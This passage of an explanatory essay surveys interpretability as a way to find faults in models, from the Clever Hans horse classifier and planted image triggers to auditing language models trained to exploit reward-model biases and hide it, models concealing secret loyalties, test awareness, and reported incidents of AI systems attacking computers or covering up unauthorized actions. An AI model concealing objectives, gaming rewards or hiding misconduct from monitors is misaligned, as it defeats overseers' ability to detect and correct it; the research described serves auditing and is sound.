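In some groups the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in others the corner with the tag. The researchers then tested this finding by changing the photographs. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse.

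*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later applied a different explanation method to horse photographs from the same collection, and that method also highlighted the watermark and the rider. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mentions a related fault in neural networks that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to the pictures.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to collections of millions of pictures, where nobody could look at every heatmap. They also showed how to remove a fault once someone has found it. Deleting every photograph with a tag and retraining would work, but it would throw away good pictures of horses, and retraining a large model takes a lot of computation.

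One of their alternatives leaves the model almost unchanged. They collect pictures with and without the artefact and find the direction $v$, in the numbers inside the network, that best separates the two groups. They then add a step that replaces the network's internal activity $a$ with

$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - \bar{a})$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $\bar{a}$ is the average activity for pictures without the artefact. If a tagged photograph scores 7 along the tag direction and clean photographs score 1 on average, the new step changes the 7 to a 1 and leaves everything at right angles to that direction alone. The other alternative is to add the artefact to training pictures of every class and train a little longer. A tag that appears on cars and sheep as often as on horses no longer helps the model recognise a horse.

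Anders and colleagues report that these methods significantly reduced reliance on such artefacts, but they warn against a third approach, penalising a model whenever its heatmap highlights the wrong area. Other researchers had shown that they could change a model's heatmaps arbitrarily without changing its predictions. A penalised model might therefore learn to produce clean heatmaps while still using the tag, much as the model in Google's accidental training run stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

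People still have to decide what counts as a fault. A tag in a photo has nothing to do with horses, but horses often have riders, and whether a classifier should use the rider as evidence depends on the classifier's purpose. Anders and colleagues say this makes Clever Hans faults harder to detect than backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. A backdoor overrides the real evidence in a picture, whereas a Clever Hans artefact usually appears alongside that evidence and has a weaker influence.

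### Planted faults in image classifiers

The horse photographs show that explanations can expose an unknown fault, but not how often explanations miss such faults. To measure that, researchers have to plant faults themselves, as Räuker and colleagues recommended.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious correlation. They trained classifiers on X-rays and on dog photographs after adding a small text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the images in one class. After confirming that the classifiers relied on the added artefact, they tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, scores for human concepts, and lists of the training examples that had most influenced an answer.

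Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help an auditor who doesn't know which artefact a faulty model relies on. Such an auditor may only have ordinary pictures to try, so the researchers compared explanations of faulty and sound models on those pictures. If the explanations look alike, the auditor gets no warning. The researchers found that the explanations were ineffective in this situation, especially for artefacts that are hard to see in a heatmap, such as blur. Feature attributions also raised false alarms by suggesting that a model relied on an artefact it had not learned to use.

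With the horses, the tagged photographs were available to SpRAy, and the tag showed up clearly as a small bright patch. A blurred background, by contrast, covers most of the picture, and a heatmap that highlights it doesn't show that the blur is what matters.

Stephen Casper and colleagues ran a harder test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, each of which caused a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches pasted onto the picture, four were changes of texture, and four were ordinary objects such as a fork. They tried 16 feature attribution tools, which often failed to highlight the trigger even in pictures that contained it.

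They also tested seven tools that generate pictures to show what a network responds to, so the tools don't require examples of the trigger. People looked at these pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, they were right 49% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. But a real auditor doesn't have a list of options that includes the right one.

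### Data scientists also overtrust their tools

A tool that reveals a fault in a model helps only if the person using it recognises the fault. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools to examine a model that predicted people's incomes, then surveyed 197 more. One tool was SHAP, and the other was a readable model that charts the effect of each feature.

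The researchers had planted common problems in the data. For example, they replaced some people's ages with the average, 38, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values. This left an odd spike at 38 in the age chart. A data scientist who understood the chart had good reason to investigate the spike.

Many participants trusted the charts without questioning them, and some used them to explain away things that should have looked suspicious. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists over-trust and misuse these tools, partly because the tools are publicly available and widely used.

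Technical knowledge helps, as it did for the students who saw that the wolf classifier relied on snow. But a spike at age 38 could reflect a real fact about incomes, and experts can invent an explanation for such a spike more easily than laypeople can.

### Hidden objectives in language models

Researchers have since run planted-fault tests on language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

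Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that could study its parameters and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. The successful teams could also search the training data for the invented documents, so the result doesn't prove that they succeeded because of explanations.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test with a new kind of explanation. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Earlier tools for studying activations produced outputs that were themselves complicated, according to Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The new tool translates activations into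 ordinary prose.

It consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations $h$ and writes a short description of them. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations, giving $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making the difference small. The researchers measure success by

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

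where $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the activations. A pair that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so a good deal of what varies in the activations does not survive the translation.

In the auditing test, the investigator was an AI agent that could question the faulty model and use tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented errors of reward models. Agents with the translation tool could succeed without any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found translations that described the habit as a known reward model bias.

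Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations down into separate features, did not help reliably. They revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected those habits.

The translations were close to a distraction for agents that could search the early training documents, because those agents usually found the invented study almost immediately. The translations also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents discovered. A version of the tool that read a later layer of the network often mentioned specific biases but never reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the root cause.

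The researchers had also changed the marking rules after finding that the old ones gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model. The change seems reasonable, but it favours tools that supply such evidence.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a broader test than one model with one planted fault. It includes 56 models that each hide one of 14 kinds of behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Their AI investigator did best with tools that only put varied questions to the model. Tools that looked inside the model sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well when tested separately did little to improve the investigator's results. Even a good explanation may not help if the investigator doesn't know when to use it or how to follow it up.

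### From full understanding to usable tools

Lindsey says Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain networks fully, partly because this has proved difficult and translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools that do this, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The change also reflects the need to investigate incidents after they happen. Lindsey mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. To find the cause, investigators often need to know what a model was representing internally when it acted, which its reasoning trace may leave out.

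Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes the team's shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

Cammarata thinks the case for full understanding is stronger than this suggests. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that shaped early research, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, Cammarata reports, 99 to 100% of them are. If that holds for large language models, researchers could study a network's parts directly, without a second model to translate them. But having interpretable neurons doesn't show that people can use them to find faults, so this approach needs to be tested on planted faults too.

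### Could a fluent translation reassure auditors?

A translation of a model's activations into text reads like a rationale, and rationales can make people accept wrong answers. Training on human approval can reward rationales for a confident tone, but the translator's reward depends on whether another model can rebuild the activations from the text, regardless of whether people like it.

The translations still start out plausible. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the verbaliser to imitate Claude's summaries, which were short paragraphs with bold headings, because it produced nonsense without this step. The verbaliser keeps this style through the main training, although its writing gets worse.

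The translations contain many false statements, and the rate stays about the same throughout training. The false statements are usually related to the text's subject, which makes them harder to notice than wild ones. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one translation named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Auditors can check statements about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar way to check a statement that the model is planning to deceive someone.

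Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several points, and confirm them by other means. They did this when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The translations suggested that the model had decided early on that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

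In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations included references to deception, which could have alarmed an auditor. But these appeared only when the model gave its answer, and a separate method showed that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on its own answer more than on the calculator's. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

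Used like this, a translation is a source of ideas to test, and a false one mainly wastes time. The danger is greater when an auditor finds nothing alarming and takes that as a sign of safety. Suppose 20% of the models an auditor examines have a serious fault, and that translations mention a fault in 60% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. When the translations mention one, the chance that the model is faulty rises to 60%. When they don't, it falls only to

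$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = 10\%$$

An auditor who has read hundreds of calm, sensible descriptions of the model's thoughts may feel much surer than that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 kinds of test, the translations showed this suspicion in more than 5% of the model's responses, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was suspicious. But the tool also missed some suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the translations detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it openly. The researchers had translated only 50 points in each long response, because translating every point takes too much computation. They also acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for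 a backdoor.

The auditing experiment can't show whether translations reassure people too much. Its auditors were AI agents, and the model they examined was always faulty, so they had no chance to approve a faulty model over a sound one or raise a false alarm about a sound one. A better test would give human auditors a mix of sound and faulty models, let half of the auditors read translations, and count the faulty models each group approved. It should also record the auditors' confidence, since the data scientists Kaur studied show that experts can be confident in a tool they misread.

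### What should count as evidence of a fault

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three standards for claims about how a model works. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning it holds up when researchers repeat the analysis or change the inputs. It should also predict what the model will do in untested cases.

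The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. A researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. If all the doctors in the training data were men and all the men were doctors, the neuron could be detecting either doctors or men. Only a neuron that detects doctors would show that the model infers gender from profession. The researcher can tell which it detects by trying sentences about a female doctor or a male nurse, for which the two readings make different predictions.

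Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, which make a model answer through concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

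These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not experimental results, and may not apply to every claim made with a given method. The claim about the horse classifier began with heatmaps but still met all three standards. Removing the tag could have disproved it, a later study using another method agreed with it, and it predicted how the classifier would label a picture of a car.

Translations can also meet the standards. In a test on rhyming verse, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a translation to give the model's planned rhyme as "mouse" instead of "rabbit", turned the edited text back into activations, and fed the difference into the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that the translation captured something the model used, though imperfectly.

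Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, treat explanation as one of four parts of the study of trained models. The others are verification, which checks whether a model works; control, which changes its behaviour; and interfaces, which help people use what the other three produce. The paper also ranks tests of a model by difficulty. Level 1 uses the model's training data, level 2 uses new data of the same kind, and level 3 uses data from another time, place or device. At level 4 testers search for failures without seeing inside the model, and at level 5 they have full access to its inner workings.

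The horse classifier passed at level 2. Testing it on photographs from a different source, at level 3, would probably have revealed its fault without any heatmaps. Biecek and Samek list several faults that researchers found by targeted testing alone. In one study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses or treatments in 37% of paired medical cases that differed only in the patient's gender or race. In another, about 1% of transcripts from the speech recognition system Whisper contained invented sentences. They also cite an attack on a supposedly readable model, in which small changes to a photograph of a bird led the model to explain it by comparison with cars.

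Afroogh and colleagues go further and propose that the field certify performance instead of explaining outputs afterwards. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about its internal workings. The proposal targets explanations meant to win users' trust. It still allows technical study of models, and they accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

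Tests are better evidence than explanations for deciding whether to release a system, but a test that finds a problem may not reveal its cause. Certifiers could have recorded that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. To fix this problem, the developers had to know that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer.
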